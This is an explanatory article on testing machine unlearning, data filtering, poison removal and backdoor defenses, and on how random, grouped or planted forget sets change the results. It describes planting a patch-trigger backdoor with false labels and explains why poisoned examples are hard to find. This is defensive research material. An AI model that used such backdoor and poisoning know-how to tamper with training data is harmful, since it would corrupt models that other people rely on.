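# How the choice of target changes the results of tests of data filtering, unlearning, poison removal and backdoor defenses

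## What does it mean to remove training data, and what is removal tested on?

Removing training data from a machine-learning model means making the model what it would have been if it had never learned from certain examples. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted in response to the examples. Deleting the files doesn't undo those adjustments. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists the usual reasons for removing data: privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a "right to be forgotten", and some data turn out to be mislabelled, out of date or tampered with. Developers of language models also have reason to remove text that could teach a model dangerous skills.

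Researchers have built several kinds of methods for these purposes, and they test each one on a target they choose, which may be examples picked at random, examples that belong together, or examples that somebody planted. The choice of target can decide the result. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning methods on several kinds of corrupted data and found that each existing method did well on some kinds and failed badly on the rest.

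### Four families of method

Data filtering acts before training. The developer removes whatever matches a description of the target from the collected data and trains on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn up. For the main phase of training they dropped all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the collection. For a shorter final phase they also tried a milder version, in which a text classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The result depends on the description because the developer has no list of the harmful documents, and any that the terms or the classifier miss are used in training in full. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)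 filters single tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and suggests that the approach would extend to vaguer targets, such as stories about misbehaving AI.

Unlearning happens after training. The method takes the trained model and a list of the training examples whose influence should be removed, called the forget set. The remaining training examples make up the retain set. If someone asks a company to delete ten photographs, those photographs are the forget set.

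Poison removal also starts from a trained model, but usually with an incomplete list of the poisoned examples, which are training examples that an adversary has altered or added to change what the model does. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that a developer working with web data can hope to find only a fraction of these examples. Staff might carefully check a random sample, find some tampered examples, and have good reason to think that the unchecked data contains more. The identified fraction is the share of the harmful data that they have found.

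Defenders against backdoors often know even less about what they must remove. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) controls the training process but does not know the trigger or whether the data contain poison. The defender in *SCR* (2026) is equally uninformed but has a small set of labelled examples known to be clean. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defense and found that nearly 60% of the defenses work on the finished model, 33% intervene during training, and very few clean the data beforehand.

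These families of methods overlap. A backdoor defense that cleans the data before training is effectively a filter, and most poison removal tools come from unlearning. In practice, the families differ in what information the developer has at the start.

### Finding the target and erasing its effect

Removing training data means finding the examples and erasing their effect on the model. For a filter, nearly all the difficulty is in finding them, because a model has nothing to erase from examples it never trained on. In a standard unlearning test, the experimenter gives the method the complete forget set, so the score measures only erasing. The same is true when experimenters plant poison and give the method a full list of it. Goel and colleagues run each method ten times, giving it between 10% and 100% of the list, to measure whether it can also undo the effect of examples that nobody has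 identified.

A backdoor defense normally isn't given a list of the data to remove. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, distinguishes detecting that a model contains a backdoor from removing it. Even a good detector may leave its user knowing that the model is compromised but unable to repair it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that finding backdoored training examples is impossible without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just one more feature of the pictures that carry it. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Pictures that no one has tampered with contain similar shortcuts, so the data alone doesn't show which shortcuts are attacks. In CIFAR-10, a standard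 collection of small labelled photographs, antlers make a model lean toward "deer", and a person can exploit this by adding antlers to a picture of something else.

Every defense therefore rests on some assumption, for example that poisoned examples cluster apart from clean ones inside the model, or that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model's output most. This assumption is harder to break because, they reason, any stronger feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own. But legitimate examples of a rare group can resemble an attack, because natural features can also be strong. In their example, a single extra photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that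 breed.

### Three kinds of target

Suppose an image classifier learns to sort pictures into ten classes, such as "dog" and "airplane", from 50,000 labelled photographs, as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. The developer wants to remove 500 of these photographs.

The 500 might be drawn uniformly at random from the whole set. Nothing would then distinguish them as a group from the other 49,500, and a model trained without them would treat them like any new photographs. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and retrained from scratch. The retrained model misclassified 5.24% of the removed pictures and 5.74% of a separate test set.

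The 500 pictures might instead be all the pictures of one breed of dog. They would then be a coherent group, which is a target whose members share a feature such as a class, topic, author or minority. The other dogs stay in the training data, so the outcome depends on how closely the missing breed resembles them. A model trained on pictures of golden retrievers should have little trouble classifying a Labrador as a dog, but it might well classify a hairless breed as something else.

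*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) shows how wide the range is. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the second of which has 100 narrow categories of 500 training pictures each, grouped into 20 broad classes. They left out one group at a time and trained an 18-layer network from scratch on the rest.

| Pictures left out | Label the model must give | Accuracy on them, trained on everything | Accuracy on them, trained without them |
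|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pictures | one of ten classes | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| All pictures of the sea | broad class | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| All pictures of rockets | broad class (vehicles) | 79.3% | 10.7% |
| All pictures of rockets | "rocket" | 80.9% | 0% |

A model seems to learn most of what it needs to classify images of the sea from other outdoor scenes. It learns much less about rockets from lawnmowers and trams, which are in the same broad class. The last row follows logically, because a model never trained on the label "rocket" cannot learn when to use it. The removed breed of dog, whose label is just "dog", belongs somewhere between the sea and the rockets.

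The remaining possibility is planted content, such as 500 photographs of horses, ships and other things, each with a small white patch in the corner and the false label "airplane". Goel and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10, with a patch that covered 0.3% of the image, about three pixels. A model trained on all 50,000 pictures learns to label any picture with the patch "airplane". A model trained without the 500 doesn't learn this, so it labels a patched horse "horse". Its accuracy on patched pictures, scored against the true labels, should be about the same as on ordinary photographs. The desired result is therefore that it nearly always gets the patched pictures wrong when scored against the false labels in the training file.

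People other than attackers also plant data. An evaluator may insert marked examples, called canaries, to measure what a model memorizes or whether a removal worked. In one scheme that Li and colleagues describe, data owners hide a trigger in their data before handing it to a company. After the company reports that it has deleted the data, the owners test whether the trigger still works.

### The retrained model and the common measures

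The usual reference for successful unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. This reference works only if the forget set is complete, because the model will relearn any poison left in the data. Even then, retraining takes too much compute to repeat for each request. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing weights and aim to approximate the retrained model with less compute.

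"The same place" needs some care, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary between runs, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Informally, unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are indistinguishable, as a group, from models retrained without the forget set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the formal version, which descends from the theory of differential privacy. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the forget set and *R* the retain set. Let *A* be the training algorithm and *U* the unlearning algorithm. Then *U* is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set *B* of possible models,

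Pr[ *U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *R*) ∈ *B* ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ *A*(*R*) ∈ *B* ] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number ε limits how far the probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ allows a small additional gap. When both are zero the two distributions are identical, and the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. For neural networks the only known exact solutions involve retraining at least part of the system. For approximate methods the values of ε and δ are generally unknown.

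Some researchers doubt that this is the right definition. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, recount two objections. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that anything was unlearned. Retraining with slightly different settings can also produce a different distribution of models, so failing to match one particular retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed. In practice, experimenters compare models' behavior using a few simple measures, each of which can make a failed removal look successful.

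Forget-set error is one minus the model's accuracy on the forget set; Fan and colleagues call it "unlearning accuracy". Whether a high error is good depends on the purpose of the removal. If the purpose is privacy, the error should match the retrained model's, which is around 5% for a random subset of CIFAR-10. If the model gets half of those pictures wrong, an observer could tell that someone had asked for their removal. If the purpose is to remove a harmful association, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error to be as high as possible.

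A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. The basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues use for unlearning trains a small classifier to tell forgotten examples from examples the model was never trained on, based on the model's loss (a measure of its error) on each. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance and counts as perfect removal. For one class of CIFAR-10, the attack was 71% accurate against the original model and 49% accurate against the retrained one. A stronger attack, LiRA, trains many stand-in models, some with a given example and some without it, and checks which group the real model's confidence on that example fits better.

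The standard measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In the running example, it is the share of new patched pictures of things other than airplanes that the model classifies as "airplane".

### How the main unlearning methods work

Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training without the forget set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they are no longer trained on, rather than training directly against the unwanted examples.

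Gradient ascent updates the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, the opposite of what ordinary training does. Zhao and colleagues note that gradient ascent alone tends to seriously damage the model's other abilities, so later variants also use ordinary training on the retain set.

Relabelling gives each example in the forget set a random label and trains the model on the relabelled examples. SalUn, by Fan and colleagues, does this but changes only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive (by default, about half of the model's weights), and trains on the retain set at the same time. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of methods for mislabelled data, describes a different version of SalUn that uses gradient ascent instead of random labels.

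SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, starts with two copies of the trained model, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that changes. Training alternates between pushing the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them toward the teacher's on the retain set, and ends with extra rounds on the retain set. Unusually high error on the forget set can reveal that those examples were removed, so a variant for privacy returns to a saved checkpoint where that error was about what it would be for a model never trained on them.

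Selective Synaptic Dampening, from Foster and colleagues, is an unlearning method that needs no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. Removing the rocket class from CIFAR-100 changed only 1.7% of the weights. The approach depends on the target data having mainly affected a small share of the weights. Schoepf and colleagues, discussing a later method built on the same idea, argue that this is likely for a trigger, which links many pictures to one label, and unlikely for mislabelled pictures with nothing in common.

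## What can a test on a random subset show?

A test on a random subset measures whether a method removes what a model has memorized about individual examples, averaged over the whole training set. On common datasets, models memorize little about the average example, so a method can change almost nothing and still get a respectable score.

### Why random subsets became the default

Drawing a random subset takes one line of code and no judgment about content. It works on any dataset, including those without labels for topic, author or subgroup, and an experimenter can repeat the draw to see how much the results vary. The score is also easy to interpret because every example has the same chance of selection, so the expected score is the average over everyone whose data went into the model.

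It is reasonable to measure that average when nobody knows who will ask for deletion. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) began with this case in *Machine Unlearning* (not the survey of the same name). Their method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. With 20 shards, one request takes about a twentieth as much computation as full retraining. They argued that a company that can't predict whose data it will have to delete can do no better than to split the data uniformly.

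Researchers have kept testing unlearning on random subsets. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) complained in *Challenging Forgets* that tests of unlearning relied heavily on random forget sets. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), who benchmarked 23 unlearning methods in *MUBox*, found that earlier work had mostly removed either random examples or whole classes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) still uses random removal of 10% and 50% of CIFAR-10 as a main test.

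### To a model that never saw it, a random forget set is a test set

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove a short lemma about random forget sets. Let |*F*| be the number of examples in the forget set, Acc_F the retrained model's accuracy on them, and Acc_T its accuracy on new data from the same source. Then for any gap ε,

Pr[ |Acc_T − Acc_F| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2 |*F*| ε²).

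Because the forget set was chosen at random and the retrained model never trained on it, its examples are equivalent to a fresh sample. If each example scores 1 when the model gets it right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the scores are independent, each has an expected value of Acc_T, and their average is Acc_F. The result then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The proof assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

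By the formula, the chance of a gap of two percentage points or more is below 4% with 5,000 examples. That limit applies only to gaps of 20 points or more when there are 50 examples.

In published results, the retrained model's error on the random subset is mostly close to its error on the test set. Fan and colleagues got nearly the same result as in the SalUn experiment, with an error of 5.28% on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and 5.62% on the test set. The errors in *MUBox* were further apart, at 9.9% on 1,000 random pictures and 7.1% on the test set. That gap is more than three times the sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The training and test pictures may differ slightly.

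The lemma limits how much a test on a random subset can show. An untouched model labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly, and a retrained model is about as accurate on the forget set as on the test set. No removal and perfect removal therefore differ in forget-set accuracy only by the gap between training and test accuracy, which is around five points on CIFAR-10. Both models correctly label the other 95% or so of the forget set.

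The distance almost vanishes on easier data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues removed a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates. They found that the untouched and retrained models differed barely more on the forgotten digits than on the rest, and they warn that any method may appear to succeed on MNIST while doing very little.

*Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that random examples add no meaningful information to what the remaining data already provide, so there is nothing to remove. That seems too strong for CIFAR-10. The five points are real and come from the model's memory of particular pictures, which is what a privacy request is about. Zhao and colleagues claim more narrowly that leaving the model alone may be acceptable for examples it has hardly memorized.

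The lemma also implies that raising forget-set error above the retrained model's isn't unlearning. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) omits forget-set accuracy for random sets and judges membership inference by how close the result is to the retrained model's rather than to 50%.

### Gradient ascent on random subsets

The lemma counts against gradient ascent, which is designed to raise the loss on the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network. They removed random sets of 10, 100 and 500 pictures, and structured sets of the same sizes chosen for their influence on the model's predictions.

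Their measure compares 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each picture, it takes how strongly each model favors the correct label and computes the distance between the two resulting distributions, with zero being a perfect score. They reported the 95th percentile over pictures, so a method could not pass by doing well on the easy majority. They tried 35 combinations of settings for plain gradient ascent and 48 for a version that adds ordinary training on the retain set, and published every run instead of only the best.

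Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. On random sets, some runs of plain gradient ascent brought the model's results on the forget set closer to those of a retrained model, but did significant damage elsewhere. When the forget set was only 10 random pictures, a few runs seemed to succeed without damage. The researchers call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", because identifying those runs required comparing them with retrained models, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. Some structured sets were harder still, and no run showed any sign of unlearning the most influential pictures.

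Suppose that a simple linear classifier's forget set contains every kind of example in the same proportions as its retain set, as a large random draw roughly would. Removing the forget set then leaves the average loss unchanged, so retraining, which minimizes that loss, gives the same weights as before. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training instead minimizes the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. These averages are equal, so they cancel and leave only the regularization penalty, which favors small weights and pulls every weight to zero. This erases everything the classifier had learned, when the weights should have stayed the same.

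Developers avoid this outcome by stopping early or giving the forget set less weight. But without a retrained model to compare against, they have no good way to know when to stop or how much weight to give it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models, and they exempt methods that never train the model to do worse on the forget set.

### What a model would score if nobody touched it

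The 2024 experiment by Fan and colleagues can be used to score the option of leaving the model unchanged. They removed random tenths of CIFAR-10 from an 18-layer network, ran each method ten times, and took four measures: forget-set error, a membership score, and accuracy on the retain and test sets. The "average gap" is the mean distance of these four measures from the retrained model's values, and smaller is better.

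The membership score here is the share of the forget set that an attack judges not to have been in the training data, so a higher score means more pictures look forgotten. Even the retrained model scores only 12.86%, because it responds to most of the forget set much as it does to the pictures it was trained on.

The published table has no row for an untouched model, but its scores can be estimated roughly. Such a model would classify almost every forgotten picture correctly, and the attack would identify almost all of them as training pictures, so both scores would be near zero. Its accuracy on the retain and test sets would be about the same as the retrained model's. The average gap from the retrained model is then (5.28 + 12.86 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 4.5. The assumption about the attack looks safe because in *MUBox*, which includes an untouched model, a comparable attack classified only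 0.4% of 1,000 random training pictures as unseen.

| Model | Forget-set error (%) | Membership score (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.28 | 12.86 | 100.00 | 94.38 | 0 |
| SalUn | 1.48 | 16.19 | 99.98 | 93.95 | 1.89 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 5.08 | 10.96 | 97.46 | 91.02 | 2.00 |
| CF-k | 0.02 | 0.76 | 99.98 | 94.45 | 4.36 |
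| Random relabelling (RL) | 3.59 | 28.02 | 99.97 | 93.74 | 4.38 |
| *Untouched (calculated, not measured)* | *about 0* | *about 0* | *about 100* | *about 94* | *about 4.5* |
| Boundary shrinking (BS) | 5.72 | 27.15 | 94.29 | 87.45 | 6.84 |
| SCRUB | 12.42 | 22.43 | 88.31 | 83.15 | 9.91 |

Only three of the nine approximate methods in the experiment clearly beat the untouched model: SalUn, fine-tuning, and a variant of fine-tuning that favors sparse weights, with a gap of 2.31. Four more are within half a point of the untouched model, and boundary shrinking and SCRUB do worse.

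CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers of the network and barely changes the model, so its measured gap of 4.36 is essentially the untouched model's gap. Random relabelling has almost the same average gap because it overshoots. It gets much of the way to the right forget-set error, but it makes more than twice as many pictures look unseen as retraining does. The average gap counts the size of each difference from retraining but not its direction, so a method that does almost nothing can score about the same as one that overshoots.

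SCRUB's figures need caution because the standard deviation of its forget-set error across the ten runs was 19.82 points, which is larger than the average. A few ruined models probably account for most of the gap. In experiments by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, SCRUB's models stayed close to the untouched model. The two sets of experiments used different settings, which may well explain why the results differ.

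Even SalUn, the best of the nine, produced little more than a quarter of the forget-set error that retraining did. A reader who saw only its gap of 1.89, without the untouched model's figure, would have trouble telling how far the method had moved the model toward the retrained one. Reporting that figure takes little extra work, since every unlearning experiment starts from an untouched model. *MUBox* includes it, and shows that five methods still classified all 1,000 pictures in the forget set correctly, as the untouched model did.

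These small differences are harder to measure on a small forget set. If the true error rate is 5%, an estimate from 50 random examples has a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 0.6 for 5,000 examples. A retrained model with this error rate would make no mistakes on 50 random pictures about one time in thirteen, and the test could not then distinguish it from a model that had forgotten nothing.

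Cosma and Finke (2026) had this problem in *RULER* with a set of German credit records, where their smallest forget set had ten records. A method passed their test if a membership attack's accuracy was within five points of 50%. On those ten records, the attack was 70% accurate against the retrained model, so perfect removal failed the test.

### What random subsets are good for

A random subset of customers can show a company how much its model reveals about a typical customer. But the average result can hide a few people whose data is badly exposed, which is why stronger membership attacks score each example separately. Tests of a model's outputs can also miss traces of the data inside the model. Cosma and Finke tested four unlearning methods on random forget sets from ten tabular datasets. All four passed the usual tests on average, but the models' internal representations of the forgotten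 records differed from a retrained model's in 10 of 12 conditions. The differences were tiny, and the researchers did not show that anyone could exploit them.

Membership attacks are also more reliable on random subsets. If the forgotten examples differ in content from the examples used for comparison, the attack may respond to that difference rather than to whether the model trained on them. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei ran five versions of a membership attack on 1,000 pictures chosen to be forgotten, using a model that had trained on all of them and had not yet unlearned any. When the pictures all came from one class, two versions wrongly classified every picture as unseen. When the pictures were drawn at random from all classes, the same two versions made this error on only 11.9% and 0.1% of them.

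A random subset serves as a control that helps explain failures on other targets. If a method fails to remove 500 pictures with a planted patch, the experimenter needs to know whether it would have failed on any 500 pictures. Random subsets also expose collateral damage, because the correct change to the model is so small that any large loss of accuracy must come from the method. In *MUBox*, Selective Synaptic Dampening came close to the retrained model's test accuracy when the target was a whole class, but cut test accuracy from 93% to 50% when the target was 1,000 random pictures. *MUBox* attributes this drop to the method's sensitivity to its settings. The drop is also consistent with the method's assumption that the target data mainly affected a small share of the weights.

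### Are real deletion requests random?

Real deletion requests probably don't form a random subset of the training data, although the direct evidence is thin. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, note that unlearning methods aren't yet ready for large-scale use, so there is little record of people asking for their data to be removed from trained models. They expect requests to depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data itself.

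The nearest substitute is Google's record of requests to remove links from its search results, which Europeans have been able to make since 2014. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019) studied requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. 1,000 requesters, out of about 502,000 (*Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten*), accounted for 16% of them. The requests also clustered by subject, with 17% of removals concerning the requester's legal history. Fortune (2018) reported from an earlier release of the data that France, Germany and the UK produced just over half of the requests, and that many of the most frequent requesters were law firms and reputation-management companies.

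Requests to remove search results are an imperfect guide to the requests that model developers would get, because people can see an embarrassing link but can rarely see what their data did to a model. Still, it's hard to think of a reason why requests to developers would be spread evenly when requests to remove search results are so concentrated.

Random tests also differ from real requests in how much data they remove and which records they choose. The standard test removes a tenth of a dataset, while Bourtoule and colleagues, citing the Google study, put real requests at around a millionth. A person who asks for deletion usually wants all of their records removed, not a random few. Cosma and Finke tested both cases with a measure of how unusually close the forgotten records sit to the retained ones inside the model, where 0.50 means they blend in. Random pictures from CIFAR-10 scored about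 0.50 before any unlearning. When the target was every photograph of certain people, the score was as high as 0.94, and no method brought it down to 0.50.

Without data on who requests deletion, researchers have had to invent scenarios. Bourtoule and colleagues relaxed their assumption that requests are uniform by imagining three countries with different attitudes to privacy. With the rates they chose, a country that supplied a tenth of the data would make about half of the requests. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) compares uniform deletion with scenarios in which most requesters come from privileged groups or most come from unprivileged groups.

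Cianfarani and Cohen instead work out how much harm requesters could do if they tried. In their simplest case, the data contain two groups of about equal size, and the model makes mistakes on a group only after losing every example of it. Requesters may delete half of the data, and the company retrains perfectly each time. To do damage, they must delete a whole group, which is possible only if it makes up no more than half of the data. Requesters who coordinate can see which group is smaller, and they raise the model's expected error by about 19 percentage points. Those who act alone have to guess, and they raise it by 12.5 points. Random requests would leave about half of each group in place, so the error would not rise. Most people who ask for deletion aren't trying to do harm, as these requesters are. Still, a company that tested this model only with random deletions would conclude that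 it could safely delete half of its data.

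## Which examples are hardest to remove?

Which examples are hardest to remove depends on how failure is defined. If removal fails whenever the model can still label a removed picture correctly, the hardest pictures are ordinary ones, because the model can infer their labels from similar pictures left in the data. If removal fails whenever the model differs from one retrained without the removed pictures, the hardest are usually odd or mislabelled pictures, which a model gets right only by memorizing them. One 2024 paper used the first definition and another used the second, and the hardest set in one looks much like the easiest set in the other.

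### Searching for pictures that the model still gets right

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan and colleagues searched directly for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn. The inner level of their search unlearns a proposed forget set. The outer level then adjusts that set so that the unlearned model does as well as possible on the pictures it should have forgotten.

Let *wᵢ* be 1 if picture *zᵢ* is in the forget set and 0 if it is not, and let ℓ be the loss. With the size of the forget set fixed, the outer level solves

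min over *w* of Σᵢ *wᵢ* ℓ(θ(*w*); *zᵢ*) + γ‖*w*‖²,

where θ(*w*) stands for the weights that the inner level produces by minimizing

Σᵢ [(1 − *wᵢ*) ℓ(θ; *zᵢ*) − *wᵢ* ℓ(θ; *zᵢ*)].

The inner formula combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set. The γ term is a small penalty that keeps the search stable.

Solving this exactly would be very expensive. Changing one *wᵢ* changes the unlearned model, which changes its loss on every picture, so the outer level would have to trace each change through the whole inner training run. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in the inner run, so that every weight moves up or down by a fixed step β:

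θⱼ = θⱼ₋₁ − β · sign(gradient of the inner loss at θⱼ₋₁).

A tiny change in *w* almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the final weights with respect to *w* is zero almost everywhere. The term that is slow to compute therefore drops out, leaving only each picture's current loss and a small contribution from the penalty. In effect, each round moves the selection toward the pictures that the latest unlearned model gets right with the most confidence. The researchers let *w* take values between 0 and 1 during the search, ran 20 rounds, and kept the pictures with the highest values.

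The same search, run in reverse, finds the "easiest" set, on which the unlearned model does worst. The table compares the hardest and easiest sets with a random set, each a tenth of CIFAR-10. Figures below the first row are average gaps from the retrained model, so smaller is better.

| | Random set | "Worst-case" set | "Easiest" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's forget-set error | 5.28% | 0% | 43.18% |
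| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |

Even a model that never trained on the "worst-case" pictures labels all of them correctly, and the membership attack classifies every one as a training picture. A model that did train on them, with nothing removed, would give the same results, so perfect removal and no removal score almost the same. CF-k, which barely changes the model, therefore looks nearly perfect.

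The relabelling methods do badly because they change the model when retraining would not. After SalUn, the model mislabels only 0.96% of the forgotten pictures, but the attack classifies 96.43% of them as unseen. That attack result accounts for nearly all of SalUn's gap, probably because training on random labels gives the model unusually low confidence on these pictures even when it labels them correctly. Boundary shrinking, which also relabels, does broader damage, cutting test accuracy to 72%. Fan and colleagues warn that the high membership scores give a false sense of successful unlearning.

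### Sorting pictures by how far the model memorized them

Zhao and colleagues started from properties of the examples instead of searching for a set. One of these properties is the memorization score, which earlier work on memorization in neural networks had introduced. For example *i*, with features *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, in a dataset *D* with training algorithm *A*, it is

mem(*A*, *D*, *i*) = Pr[ *f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* ] for *f* trained on *D* − Pr[ *f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* ] for *f* trained on *D* without *i*.

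The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If 99% of models trained on an ordinary photograph of a horse label it correctly, and 97% of models not trained on it do too, its score is 0.02. A photograph of a horse falsely labeled "airplane" might get that label from 99% of the models trained on it and 4% of the others, for a score of 0.95.

To measure success, the researchers defined a "tug-of-war" score. It compares the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's on the forget set (*S*), the retain set (*R*) and the test set (*T*):

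ToW = (1 − |Δ_S|) · (1 − |Δ_R|) · (1 − |Δ_T|),

where each Δ is the difference between the two models' accuracies. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match. They built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, containing the lowest memorization scores, the scores nearest 0.5, and the highest scores.

| | Low memorization | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
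| ToW: untouched model | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| ToW: fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| ToW: SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| ToW: SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| ToW: random relabelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Leaving the model unchanged gets an almost perfect score on the pictures it hardly memorized. On the highly memorized set, the score is at most about 0.23, because the unchanged model gets every picture right and the retrained model gets only 23.4% right.

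Most methods do worse on more memorized pictures, but relabelling methods do best on the most memorized ones. They train a model to give wrong answers, which brings it closer to a retrained model when the retrained model would also be mostly wrong. On the least memorized pictures, this training causes errors that retraining would not. SalUn's accuracy on those pictures, for example, fell to 81.3%.

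This reversal may not hold in general. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, SalUn's score fell from 0.964 on the low-memorization set to 0.538 on the high-memorization set, and random relabelling's fell from 0.770 to 0.409. The best method for the most memorized pictures, at 0.889, was a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. Even the CIFAR-10 results come from only six runs of each relabelling method and three of each other method, and the uncertainty is large enough that SalUn's lead over SCRUB on the high-memorization set could be chance.

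### One study's hardest set resembles the other's easiest

Fan and colleagues' "worst-case" set probably consists mostly of pictures with low memorization scores. They did not calculate those scores, but several results support this inference.

The two studies' results match most closely in how SalUn behaves. On the "worst-case" set, the attack judged 0% of the pictures unseen by the retrained model and 96.43% unseen after SalUn. On Zhao and colleagues' low-memorization set, the figures were 1.0% and 96.0%. The "easiest" set appears to be at the opposite end of the memorization scale. The retrained model gets 43.18% of it wrong, between the error rates for Zhao and colleagues' medium and high sets, and CF-k is far from retraining because there is something to remove. The two groups trained their networks differently, reaching about 94% and 84% test accuracy, so the numbers are not strictly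 comparable.

Other results suggest that the "worst-case" pictures duplicate information in the rest of the data. Fan and colleagues could enlarge the set to 34% of CIFAR-10, about 17,000 pictures, and a model trained on the remainder still labelled every removed picture correctly. Removing the "worst-case" tenth left test accuracy slightly higher than removing a random tenth. On CIFAR-100, training without such pictures gave better test accuracy than training on everything. In a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair color, the search mostly selected blond women, the usual combination in that dataset. Fan and colleagues likewise suggest that these examples are hard to forget because they correlate strongly with the data that remain.

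The memorization score measures the effect of removing one example at a time, so a low average score doesn't prove that a whole set is redundant. If the data contains two copies of an unusual picture, each has a low score because the model can still learn the label from the other. Removing both could change the model a great deal. Testing whether a set is redundant requires removing all of it and retraining, as both groups did.

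Fan and colleagues used their search to choose a tenth of the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They removed 90% of the pictures in each chosen class, keeping the rest so that the model wouldn't lose the label completely. The retrained model got 45.92% of the removed pictures wrong, compared with 72.92% when the classes were chosen at random. The search had still found the classes that were easiest to relearn from what was left, but the removed pictures were no longer fully redundant, since retraining without them made a large difference.

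The disagreement is partly about whether the retrained model is the right reference. Fan and colleagues suggest that if retraining can't make a model forget these sets, researchers should reconsider calling retraining "exact" unlearning. That conclusion seems wrong for privacy requests, because a correct label that the model would have given anyway reveals little about whether a particular photograph was in the data. But if the developer wants the model to lose an ability, a correct answer is a failure no matter which data the model learned it from.

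Their experiment with an image generator is closer to that second purpose. They used prompts that combined ten objects with ten painting styles, and tried to make the model forget ten of the 100 combinations. When the ten were chosen at random, the model no longer painted them accurately after unlearning. When they were the "worst-case" ten, which included horses in the style of Van Gogh, it still painted them accurately. They compared the results with the original generator rather than a retrained one, so the experiment shows a failure to erase the combinations. A model that can paint horses in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style may not need examples of Van Gogh-style horses to paint them.

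### What the entanglement score measures

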